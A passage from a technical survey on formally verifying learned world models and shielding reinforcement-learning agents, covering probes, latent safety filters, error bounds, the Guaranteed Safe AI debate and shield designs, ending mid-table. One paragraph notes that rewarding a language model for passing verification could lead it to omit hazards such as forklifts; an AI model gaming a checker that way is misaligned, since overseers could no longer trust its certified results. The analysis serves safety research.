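A classifier that reads a fact from a network's activations is called a probe. Li and colleagues state what a probe must satisfy before we can say that the network represents the fact. If w is the true situation, α(w) the observation of it and f(α(w)) the latent state, the probe g must satisfy

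g(f(α(w))) = c(w),

where c(w) is the correct description of the situation, such as "collision" or "no collision". Both g and c must be simple functions, although in practice the equation needs to hold only approximately.

They add two conditions to rule out trivial cases. A representation is "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract the same fact directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none could extract it from the output. A model checker doesn't need either condition, because it can use a correct label regardless of its source.

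Their third condition, that the representation be causal, does matter to a checker. The latent state may store a fact in one part while the rest of the network reads only the other. A probe might then correctly detect a shelf in front of the robot while the dynamics network predicts that the robot drives through it. The label would be right for the current state, but the later predicted states would be wrong.

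To test whether a model uses a representation, one can change the representation and see whether the output changes. Researchers found one neuron in a language model trained on product reviews that tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing the neuron at 1 made the model write positive text, and fixing it at 0 made the text negative. For a world model, one could edit the latent state to put a shelf in the robot's path and check whether the model now predicts a collision. A probe alone is not enough to show that a model uses what the probe reads. Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks often played moves that were illegal on the board a probe read from their activations.

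Kim and colleagues trained two world models on a task that involves heating wax in a pan. Both received only colour images as input, but one also had to reconstruct the infrared image. A probe for overheating did no better on this second model's encoder than on the first's, yet the second model predicted overheating better over 16 steps, with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 0.943 against 0.899. Its safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the other model's filter did so in only 3. The second model seems to have learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, although it still could not determine the wax's temperature, and its filter lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures.

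### Hazards missing from the latent state

An encoder can also discard a hazard that is visible in the camera images. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball rolling through a maze with one randomly placed block. The images showed the block, but the world model's encoder was trained only to help predict the next latent state and the ball's motion. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hit the block in the other. The encoder gave both scenes in every pair almost identical latent states.

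They divided the latent states into 100 clusters and the actions into nine groups, then measured the share of safe transitions that fell in the same cell (one cluster paired with one action group) as a hazard. They call this share the overlap, and they prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe transitions to refuse every recorded hazard. A finite model has the same problem, since a cautious builder has to mark every cell that contains a hazard as unsafe.

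The table compares three ways of using the safety labels. In the other columns, a trained classifier replaced the cells, with a threshold meant to miss at most 2 per cent of hazards on average.

| Use of the safety labels | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
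| Extra term in the world model's training | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on the labels | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of hazards overall, but the first accepted 15 per cent of those caused by the block. Using 200 clusters only reduced its overlap to about 85 per cent, and no practical amount of splitting could separate scenes with almost identical latent states. The separate encoder works much better for filtering, and the robot reached as many goals with it as with no filter. The encoder is less useful to a model checker because it needs a camera image as input, and this world model predicts only latent states.

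Some omissions from the latent state make a safety proof impossible. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart that balances a pole on a track, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Two runs with the same pole motion but different cart positions and speeds produced identical latent states throughout. One cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds. The latent model predicted the pole's motion perfectly, so checking its prediction error would not have revealed the problem.

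When the information missing from the latent state can affect safety only by a limited amount, a proof about the latent model can still hold for the original system. Its margin must cover the error in the latent dynamics and the largest difference in safety between states that share a latent state. Adding a training term that made the cart's position readable from the latent state cut the typical estimate of that difference from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where the centre of the track is 1 and the edge is 0.

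A better encoder cannot recover a hazard that the sensors never recorded. A robot's camera image is the same whether or not a forklift is waiting around a corner, so both situations get the same latent state and label. Memory helps only if the robot saw the forklift earlier. In Kim and colleagues' wax task, colour images reveal little about temperature. A probe on these images was right 87 per cent of the time, but the average of its accuracies on safe and overheated cases was only 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

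In another experiment, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can show a spill but not whether the bottle is full. The colour-only world model gave less than a 20 per cent chance of a spill to over half of the movements that caused one. When the filter's threshold was lowered to make it more cautious, the robot spilled in only 14 per cent of trials with a full bottle, but it also would not tip the empty bottle in 82 per cent of trials. Adding a touch sensor to the gripper reduced that 82 per cent to 40 per cent, with the same spill rate.

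## What does a proof about the abstraction say about the real environment?

A proof about a finite model applies to a real warehouse only if we can bound how much the finite model differs from the network and how much the network differs from the warehouse. Most methods bound at most one of these differences.

| Method | Finite model against network | Against the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering and query learning (Merrill and Tsilivis; Weiss and colleagues) | Tested on sample strings | Not addressed |
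| Cells and probability intervals (Adams and colleagues) | Proved for every state in a region | Not addressed |
| Finite latent models (Delgrange and colleagues) | Not needed, since the network's latent space is the finite model | Average one-step error, measured on samples |
| Abstractions built from samples (Reed and colleagues; Nazeri and colleagues) | Not needed | Bounded with a stated confidence, if the dynamics are as smooth as assumed |

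For finite latent models, one can calculate how much the measured error allows anyone to conclude about the environment.

### A bound on the gap in collision probability

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, start from the local loss L_P, the average difference between the finite model's next-state probabilities and the real ones. They prove that

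average |V − V̄| ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ).

V is the discounted probability of reaching a labelled state, such as a collision, in the real environment, and V̄ is the same quantity in the finite model. The average is over the states the latent policy visits in the environment and the actions it takes there.

Let Δ be the average gap. In one step, the finite model and the environment assign different probabilities to the next abstract state. Because values lie between 0 and 1, this difference changes the value by at most L_P on average. The rest of the gap comes from the gap at the next state, which also averages Δ because, in the long run, the next state has the same distribution as the current one. Discounting multiplies both parts by γ, so Δ ≤ γ(L_P + Δ), and solving for Δ gives the bound.

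Delgrange and colleagues published their 2023 losses without the resulting bounds, but these are easy to calculate. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 times the loss, which gives about 13 for Lunar Lander (loss 0.131) and 40 for CartPole (loss 0.40). The gap can never exceed 1, so these bounds are uninformative. Lunar Lander's bound drops below 1 only if γ is below about 0.88, which means looking ahead eight or nine steps. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 at γ = 0.99 would require a loss L_P of about 0.0005, some 260 times smaller than Lunar Lander's.

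In 2021, Delgrange and colleagues described their losses, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, as upper bounds on the value difference. By their theorem, this is true only when the discount factor γ is at most 0.5.

A better proof would not remove the factor of 99, because the real gap can come close to the bound. Suppose a robot has a 0.0005 chance of colliding at each step, and the finite model is perfect except that it leaves out collisions. Its loss is then about 0.0005, so the bound allows a gap of about 99 × 0.0005 = 0.0495 in discounted collision probability. The real probability is about 0.047, and the finite model's is 0.

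The bound also limits only the average gap over visited states, whereas a checker usually reports the value at the starting state. In a 200-step episode, the starting state accounts for one step in 200, so the gap there could be 200 times the average. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 at the start would then need a loss of about 0.0000025.

### Measuring the loss

The published losses are overestimates because Delgrange and colleagues use an estimate that counts the environment's randomness as error. A perfect model of a fair coin gives probability 0.5 to whichever side comes up, so its estimated loss is 0.5, although its true loss is 0.

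This matters a great deal if the target loss is 0.0005, because even a perfect model of a world that flips one fair coin every 1,000 steps has an estimated loss of 0.0005. The method could certify a loss that small only where transitions between abstract states are almost deterministic, and merging many real states into one usually prevents that.

The estimate also needs enough data. To get within ε of its long-run value with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy must run for

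T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 21,900 steps. However, the value bound multiplies this error by 99 as well, so an uncertainty of 0.01 in the loss becomes 0.99 in the collision probability. Knowing the value bound to within 0.01 would take about 215 million steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how much the measurements vary, and a sharper inequality would need far fewer steps when the loss is tiny.

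The proof assumes that each step is an independent draw from the long-run distribution, but successive steps of a real robot are very similar. The 21,900 steps make up only about 110 episodes of 200 steps, so the data will probably not include a dangerous junction that comes up in one episode in 500.

One could instead run the policy and count collisions. If 299 independent episodes pass without a collision, then with 95 per cent confidence the collision probability is below 1 per cent per episode. This test takes about 60,000 steps and needs no abstraction, so for one fixed policy and one property it is much less work than the bound. A finite model is more useful for checking many properties at once or for finding a better policy, but the bound does not cover a new policy found this way.

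### What has to stay the same

The bound also requires the environment to be ergodic, meaning the agent's long-run behaviour settles into the same pattern wherever it starts. Tasks that reset after every episode meet this condition. The environment must be stationary too, so its probabilities can't change over time. If forklifts start using a new aisle, the measured loss describes the warehouse as it was before the change. Finally, the labels must be correct, which is hard to guarantee when they come from a classifier.

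The condition that the policy stays fixed is the easiest to break, since people usually build world models to improve a policy. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested what happens when the policy changes. They reproduced five agents that learn with world models, froze each agent's final model, and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it. They played each agent's original policy and the new one in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

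| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The original policies produced believable games inside their own models. When an outside policy controlled the paddle, balls disappeared or reversed direction for no reason. The new policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 of the 26 Atari games, depending on the agent. The comparison left out DIAMOND because it required too much compute. The experiment used only one training run per agent and measured scores rather than losses, but the drops are too large and consistent to be due to chance.

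A likely explanation is that fresh experience keeps correcting the model near the current policy during normal training, so the model never has to be accurate anywhere else. Freezing the models partway through training partly supported this. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER declined less, and Simulus did not decline. Giving the ball extra weight in training raised the scores of policies trained inside four of the five models by 6 to 12 points. The ball covers only a few pixels, so an error in drawing it hardly affects an average over the image, just as an error about a rare collision hardly affects L_P.

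### How far the policy may move

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, extend the bound to policies that differ from the one that collected the data. SPI stands for safe policy improvement, the study of how to change a policy without making it much worse. They measure the change by the importance ratio, which is the probability that the new policy takes an action divided by the probability that the old one does. Let D be the largest ratio over all states and actions. If D is below 1/γ, the new policy's total discounted reward in the world model differs from its reward in the environment by at most

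n(L_R/γ + K·L_P) / (1/D − γ).

Here n is the old policy's average episode length, L_R is the average error in predicted rewards, and K limits how sharply values change between nearby latent states. Both losses come from the old policy's data. The theorem also assumes that γ is above 0.5 and that the latent model does not stretch distances by a factor of 1/γ or more in one step.

The limit of 1/γ arises because changes in the probability of each choice compound along a path. If each choice can be up to D times as likely as before, a path of t steps can be up to D^t times as likely, while discounting multiplies its weight by γ^t. The errors add up like the series 1 + γD + (γD)² + …, which is finite only if D is below 1/γ.

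At γ = 0.99, the largest ratio of new to old action probability must stay below about 1.0101, so an action that the old policy took half the time can rise to at most 50.5 per cent. Even at a ratio of 1.005, the bound is about twice as large as with no change in policy. The new policy also can't take any action that the old one never took.

This limit excludes the kind of mistake that worries Delgrange and colleagues. In one of their examples, the old policy almost never enters a certain region, so errors there barely affect the losses. The model predicts a reward of 20 there, but the real rewards are negative. The best policy in the model goes straight to the region, but it always takes an action that the old policy very rarely takes, so its importance ratio is too large for the theorem to apply.

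The theorem supports statements only about policies very close to the one that produced the data. Many model-checking questions also go beyond this limit. A checker that computes the highest collision probability over all policies, or searches for the safest policy, considers actions that may be rare in the data. To reach more distant policies, one would have to change the policy slightly, collect new data, measure the losses again and repeat.

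Changing the policy can also make the old abstract states wrong. In a small maze, two corridors end in cells where moving right gives the same reward, but moving up gives a large reward in one and a larger penalty in the other. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, gave both cells the same code, always moved right and earned about 4.8. The new algorithm, DeepSPI, gave them different codes and earned about 8.

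DeepSPI also beat PPO on average over 57 Atari games, but this does not test the theorem. A strict limit on the ratio is hard to enforce, so DeepSPI instead uses PPO's method, which removes the incentive to go beyond a chosen range. PPO's usual ranges allow ratios of 1.1 or 1.2, well above 1.01.

### Adding the model's error to a sound abstraction

Sound abstractions need stronger evidence, a limit on the network's error at every state instead of on average. If the network's prediction is always within ε of the real next state, apart from noise, the builder can treat the error as a disturbance, as Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe do for their surrogate networks. Enlarging every output box by ε before drawing the arrows then gives an abstraction whose proofs also hold for the environment.

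Suppose the one-neuron memory h' = tanh(2h + x) is a world model of a physical switch. With the cells cut at −0.5 and 0.5, a hold input takes every state in the outer negative cell to −0.60 or below. If the outer cells extend slightly past −1 and 1, the proof that a hold input keeps the state in its cell also holds for the switch, provided the model's error is at most 0.1 per step. Random noise makes the proof more sensitive to model error. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 and an input of 0.3, the chance that a neuron storing −0.958 turns positive in one step is about 0.000002, and a model error of 0.1 can raise it to about 0.00002.

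If the known limit is on the error in probabilities, the builder widens the intervals of the interval MDP instead. For the warehouse robot, driving slowly had a worst-case collision probability of 0.88 per cent, below the 1 per cent allowed. If the real next-state probabilities can differ from the network's by up to 0.002, widening each interval by that amount raises the worst case to 1.3 per cent, and the proof fails. The proof holds only if the difference is below about 0.0005 at every state.

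Such a limit could come from three places:

- **Known equations.** A program can certify that a network stays close to them, as Mathiesen and colleagues do. However, the equations are also a model of the world, and anyone who has them could often verify them directly.
- **Samples and smoothness.** Suppose neither the network nor the real switch stretches distances by more than a factor of 2. The error at any state then exceeds the error at the nearest sample by at most 4 times the distance between them. Noiseless samples 0.01 apart leave at most 0.02 of untested error. Covering the range from −1 to 1 takes about 200 samples, but the same spacing in six dimensions takes 200⁶, or 64 trillion. The smoothness of the real system also remains an assumption.
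- **Statistics.** Record the network's largest error in each of 99 runs. If a further run takes place under the same conditions, the chance that its largest error exceeds all 99 is at most 1 per cent. This needs no smoothness assumption and few runs, but a new policy or a rearranged warehouse changes the conditions.

### Can a safety case rest on a world model?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes basing such arguments on formal guarantees. Its approach combines a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of violating the specification. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes.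 It can leave out everything else, so a proof about collisions in a warehouse needs to model the forklifts but perhaps not the colour of the boxes.

Sceptics object that a proof cannot establish how a physical system will behave. It shows only what follows from its assumptions, and whether a warehouse satisfies them is an empirical question. Floors get wet, sensors fail, and people do things that nobody modelled. A certified collision probability of 0.2 per cent could mislead readers who take it for a measurement of the warehouse, because it is calculated from a model.

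The logical point is correct, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow for it by defining the guarantee "with respect to the world model". One reply is that bridge engineers face the same limitation. They calculate loads from a model of steel and add a margin, and the calculation is still useful. Another reply is that the verifier need not trust a single model. The 2024 definition allows a set of world models, and a guarantee that holds for every model in the set also holds for the warehouse if one of them describes it correctly. An interval MDP is one such set.

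Both replies depend on knowing how large the error can be. Engineers have long tested steel under loads like those a bridge will carry, and steel doesn't change when the bridge opens. A world model's errors, however, depend on where the agent goes, and an agent that plans inside the model tends to go where the model is wrongly optimistic. The frozen Atari models show how badly this can turn out. For world models learned from images, the sceptics currently have the stronger argument, because the measured losses are hundreds of times too large to bound a collision probability and nobody has a limit on the error that holds everywhere. The proponents' case is much stronger for systems with a few physical variables and well-tested equations, where the margin can cover the error.

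Delgrange, a proponent writing in 2026, concedes that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. He proposes that the agent update its error estimates as it collects data, treat poorly covered routes as uncertified, and gather more data when the safety margin shrinks. This would address changes in the policy and the environment, but it is still a research agenda rather than a working system. It also couldn't warn of a hazard before some observation revealed it.

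Another option is to give up on a guarantee for the whole world model and certify parts of it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an agent that falls short of optimal and chooses actions from the current state alone cannot stay within a fixed failure rate on every possible goal. They then examine single transitions. Their method makes the agent choose between goals that need different numbers of successes in n attempts, and the point where its choice switches reveals the transition probability it is implicitly using. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, the error in that probability p is at most

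1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

With n = 50, δ = 0.05 and a true collision probability of 0.02, the error is at most about 0.012. An error of that size is small relative to the probability of a common event but large relative to that of a rare one. The method also assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully. More importantly for this dispute, the certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can identify which parts of the world an agent understands only if someone has already measured those parts.

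Delgrange also proposes that a language model write a new world model when an agent meets an unfamiliar situation. The language model would write its guess about the environment as a program for a model checker such as Storm, then revise the program if the checker reports violations or inconsistencies. The agent would then act on the result and collect new experience. The checker can establish that the program satisfies the specification, but a program that leaves out the forklifts may satisfy it more easily than an accurate one. Delgrange suggests rewarding the language model during training when verification succeeds, which could make such omissions more common unless the reward also depends on how well the program predicts what the agent then observes.

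## Can the abstraction block unsafe actions while the agent runs?

A finite model can also be useful while the agent runs. A program called a shield can look up each action in the model just before the agent takes it, and block or replace the dangerous ones. This doesn't require proving in advance that one policy is safe, and the guarantee doesn't require the policy to stay fixed, whereas the bounds on latent models do. But the model must be right about every action the agent might try, including actions that are rare in the data.

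### Avoiding states with no safe way out

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield by solving a game. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses among the outcomes that the finite model allows, and the agent loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The program starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes those where every action could lead out of the set, until nothing changes. From any remaining state, the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the remaining set.

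One example is a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres flow in every second when its valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out every second. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the model treats any level above 99 as a possible overflow. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3.

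Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded agent never violates the safety property if the model covers everything the environment can do. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation whatever the agent did next.

### A threshold on risk

In a random world, almost every action carries some risk, so this kind of shield may block nearly everything. The alternative is to calculate the risk of each action and block only those that are too risky. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

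risk(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) · R(s'),

where R(s') is the lowest probability of an eventual collision from s', assuming the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. A model checker computes R. The shield permits an action if its risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits only the least risky one.

Suppose a warehouse robot's world has five states: a corridor, a junction, a narrow aisle, the dock and a collision. The threshold is 0.05.

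| State | Action | Next state | Risk | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | slow | junction 1 | 0.01 | yes |
| corridor | fast | junction 0.96, collision 0.04 | 0.0496 | yes |
| junction | slow | dock 0.99, collision 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| junction | fast | dock 0.96, collision 0.04 | 0.04 | yes |
| junction | shortcut | aisle 1 | 0.08 | no |
| aisle | slow | dock 0.92, collision 0.08 | 0.08 | only as the least risky |
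| aisle | fast | dock 0.80, collision 0.20 | 0.20 | no |

The lowest risk at the junction is 0.01, so driving fast in the corridor has a risk of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0496, just under the threshold. The shortcut causes no collision itself, but the shield blocks it because even the safest action in the aisle has a risk of 0.08.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses a relative rule instead. Its shield permits an action if δ times the action's risk is no more than the lowest risk in that state. With δ = 0.25, an action can be up to four times as risky as the safest one. This rule always permits at least one action, but it tolerates more risk in more dangerous states. In the example, it blocks driving fast in the corridor but permits it in the aisle, where the risk is 20 per cent.

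They tested this shield on Pac-Man, where a game ends when Pac-Man has eaten every dot or a ghost catches him. They learned how the ghosts move from games in small mazes and left the dots out of the safety model, since dots don't affect safety. The model checker Storm then computed the risk over the next ten steps. The shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent with one ghost, from 4 to 40 per cent with two and from 1 to 7 per cent with three. With four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its scores. Ten steps of lookahead were not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. In a warehouse with several forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of runs completed without a collision from 16 to 71 per cent.

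### Why a limit on each action may not limit the total

The shield in the five-state example permits driving fast in both the corridor and the junction. A robot that does both collides with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.04, or 7.8 per cent, which exceeds the 5 per cent threshold. The calculation for the corridor assumed that the robot would drive slowly afterwards, but the shield doesn't require this.

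Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield of the usual kind can both guarantee a limit on the probability of unsafe outcomes and permit every policy that meets the limit. Suppose a robot enters aisle A or aisle B with equal probability, each aisle offers one safe action and one that always causes a collision, and the collision probability must not exceed 50 per cent. A robot that crashes in A but drives safely in B meets this limit, so a shield that never interferes with a safe policy must permit the crash in A. By the same argument, it must permit the crash in B. The shield observes only the aisle that the robot enters, so it can't distinguish these robots from one that would crash in either aisle, and it lets that robot collide every time.

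The problem arises for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is both safe and as permissive as possible. For other limits, Heck and colleagues give up some permissiveness. Their online shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it permits choices it had blocked, but only if the least safe policy it would then allow still meets the limit. Updating the shield mid-episode could break the guarantee.

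The table shows results for agents trained for reward without regard to safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield permitted. The margin shield permits any action whose risk is within a fixed amount of the lowest risk of any action.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Safest actions only | Margin shield | Online shield |
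|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.047 (84%) |
| Drone, smaller map | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) |
| Drone, larger map | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.197 (73%) |

In two of the four tasks, the margin shield blocked no actions and the agent broke the limit. The online shield kept the agent within the limit each time and allowed more actions than the strictest shield.

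Another solution is to give the agent a risk budget. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), each state includes a budget, which is the probability of harm the agent is still allowed. The agent assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, can't exceed the current budget, and a collision counts as 1 in that average.

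With a budget of 0.05, the warehouse robot may drive fast in the corridor. That uses 0.04 and leaves at most 0.01/0.96, or about 0.0104, for the junction, which is enough to drive slowly there but not fast. If the robot instead drives slowly in the corridor, it reaches the junction with the full 0.05 and may drive fast there.

Budgets also avoid the problem with the two aisles, because the agent divides its budget before it knows which aisle it will enter. A budget of 0.5 can become 1 in aisle A and 0 in aisle B, but not 1 in both.

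Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules stays within the limit both during and after training. The shield must use upper bounds on the lowest risks, because the usual iterative calculation approaches them from below and would make states look safer than they are. They tested the shield on gridworlds, a data-buffer task and a version of Pac-Man, with limits between 0.1 and 5 per cent. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. Two standard methods that build the constraint into the training objective also learned to respect it but earned much less reward. The shield requires the exact transition probabilities that matter for safety.

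### When nobody knows the probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that shields that used observed frequencies as probabilities often broke the safety limit when samples were scarce. Their own shield puts an interval around each probability, as in an interval MDP, and applies the budget rule to the worst case. The policy is safe if every true probability lies within its interval, and they choose the intervals so that they contain all the true probabilities with 95 per cent confidence.

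The five-state example shows how much data this takes. If the allowed 5 per cent error is split among a dozen transitions and the robot drives slowly through the junction ten times without a collision, the upper bound on the collision probability is still about 46 per cent, so no shield can guarantee a limit of 5 per cent. After 20,000 trials with 200 collisions, the bound falls to about 1.2 per cent. Even then, the shield would not let the robot always drive fast in the corridor, because the worst-case risk is about 5.5 per cent, although the true risk is 4.96 per cent.

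The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, and small samples sometimes made it impossible to build a shield. Every shield that could be built met the limit, and as the number of samples grew, the agent's rewards rose towards those achieved with a shield that had perfect knowledge. Each safety measurement comes from 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, which is too few to detect rare failures, so only the proof supports the claim that these stay within the limit. The samples also came from a simulator that could start in any state, which a neural world model could do but a real robot usually can't.

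Automata learning can supply the model when nobody has listed the states in advance. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) learns an MDP from recorded runs, builds a shield from it, and lets the agent explore with that shield. After collecting a set number of new runs, it learns a new MDP from all the data and replaces the shield. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also learns an automaton alongside the policy, but assumes a deterministic environment. These shields can reduce violations during training, but neither method can guarantee safety, because at first there is no model to block anything, and a hazard that never appears in the runs is also missing from the model.

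### Simulating ahead with a neural world model

Latent shielding, which He, León and Belardinelli introduced in 2021, runs a recurrent world model several steps ahead in its latent space and blocks the agent's action if too many of the simulated futures are unsafe. It does not use a finite model. Approximate model-based shielding, from 2023, follows the same approach.

The share of simulated futures that end in a collision estimates the model's own collision probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, each decision needs about 740 futures for an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, and about 18,400 for one within 1 point. A model checker on a finite MDP could compute the probability exactly and in advance. Neither calculation bounds the world model's error, so the shield would still allow an unsafe action that the model wrongly predicts to be safe, as in Seo and colleagues'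 car example.

The evidence for these methods is therefore mainly experimental, as it is for Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) reports fewer violations than similar methods built on DreamerV3, but its guarantee for this version requires the world model's predictions to be well calibrated.

*RECREG* trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible and switches to it when the task policy proposes an action that is too risky. To keep the total risk within a limit, it divides the limit equally among the steps. With a limit of 5 per cent over 200 steps, each action may have a risk of only 0.025 per cent. This rule is simpler than a budget but stricter. In the five-state example, a run takes two steps, so each action may have a risk of 2.5 per cent, and the shield blocks driving fast in the corridor and also in the junction. The budget rule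 would permit either one.

Gaussian processes are a compromise between a table of probabilities and a neural network. These statistical models give a range of uncertainty with each prediction, and the range widens where data are scarce. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts from a simple backup controller and a region that the system never leaves while this controller is running. In the one-neuron memory, the cell from −1 to −0.5 is such a region when a hold input serves as the controller. The shield permits the agent's action only if the model predicts, with high probability, that the backup controller could then return the system to this region within a fixed number of steps without passing through an unsafe state.

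The proof covers any policy, including a large neural network, because it depends only on the backup controller and the model's uncertainty. Goodall and Belardinelli report no safety violations on the continuous control tasks they tested. However, someone has to supply the controller and the region. The proof also assumes that the real dynamics are smooth and the uncertainty estimates are accurate. For a camera-driven robot, finding such a region may be as hard as the original safety problem.

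### Wrong models, dead ends and hidden faults

If a shield's model overstates a danger, the shield blocks useful actions, and if the model omits a danger, the shield lets the agent run into it. One way to reduce the risk of missing dangers is to make the model deliberately pessimistic, for example by using intervals for probabilities estimated from samples. Pranger and Könighofer's software can also treat other agents, such as forklifts, as opponents who always make the worst move. The shield then needs no estimate of how they behave, but it may block nearly every route through a busy warehouse.

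The guarantee of Alshiekh and colleagues no longer holds when the environment does something the model rules out. Their game counts such a case as a win for the agent, because no strategy could have planned for it. A program can still detect the mismatch and stop the robot, unless the first sign that the model is wrong is a collision.

An absolute limit can also leave the agent with no permitted action, as in the aisle. Choosing the least risky action keeps the robot moving but breaks the limit. The budget rule avoids this by never letting a state's budget fall below the lowest risk the agent can achieve there, so a permitted action always exists as long as the model is right. Even when permitted actions exist, a shield can keep the agent from making progress, for instance if every route to the dock is slightly too risky. Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield when the agent stops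 making progress and tightening it again afterwards. This may be sensible in a game, but it removes any fixed limit on risk.

A shield can hide a bad policy. If the shield replaces an unsafe action and the agent receives the reward for the replacement, the agent gets no signal from the reward that its own choice was dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing the agent for each blocked action, but they point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. In the larger drone task, the agent's failure probability was 20 per cent with the online shield and 91 per cent without it, so the first figure alone doesn't show how much depended on the shield. Developers can test the agent without its shield in simulation, where crashes are harmless, and record how often the shield intervenes during normal use.

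## How large are the systems that have been abstracted?

Methods that divide the state space into cells have mostly handled systems with two to seven variables, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting each of n dimensions into k intervals gives k^n cells, and a transition table with one entry for each pair of cells can have k^(2n) entries for every action.

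The table below uses 20 intervals per dimension, which is fairly coarse, since each interval would be two metres long in a 40-metre aisle. An interval MDP needs 16 bytes for the two probabilities of each pair of cells. Many pairs need no entry if one step can lead only to nearby cells, so the fourth column assumes that each cell leads to three intervals along each dimension, or 3^n cells. The last column gives the memory for one bit per cell, which can record only whether the cell is safe.

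| Dimensions | Cells | Full table | Nearby cells only | One bit per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 2.6 MB | 58 kB | 50 bytes |
| 4 | 160,000 | 410 GB | 210 MB | 20 kB |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 10 billion TB | 2,700 TB | 3.2 GB |
| 16 | 6.6 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^30 TB | 4.5 × 10^17 TB | 82 million TB |

A four-dimensional grid fits on a laptop if each cell has few successors. An eight-dimensional grid would need a supercomputer, and a sixteen-dimensional one is infeasible even at one bit per cell. These figures are for a single action, and the number of actions also grows exponentially with the number of control inputs.

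*Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) describes a model of a car with five state variables and 30.7 million combinations of cell and control input. Its transition table would have taken 364 GB, but only 100 GB of memory was available.

### The largest cases

The next table lists one result from each main method, plus the larger cases from 2025 and 2026. For recurrent networks, size is the number of hidden units. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

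| Method | Network | Size of the state | Abstract states | Run time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State merging (Merrill and Tsilivis) | string classifier | 100 units | at most 4 | — | agreement on test strings |
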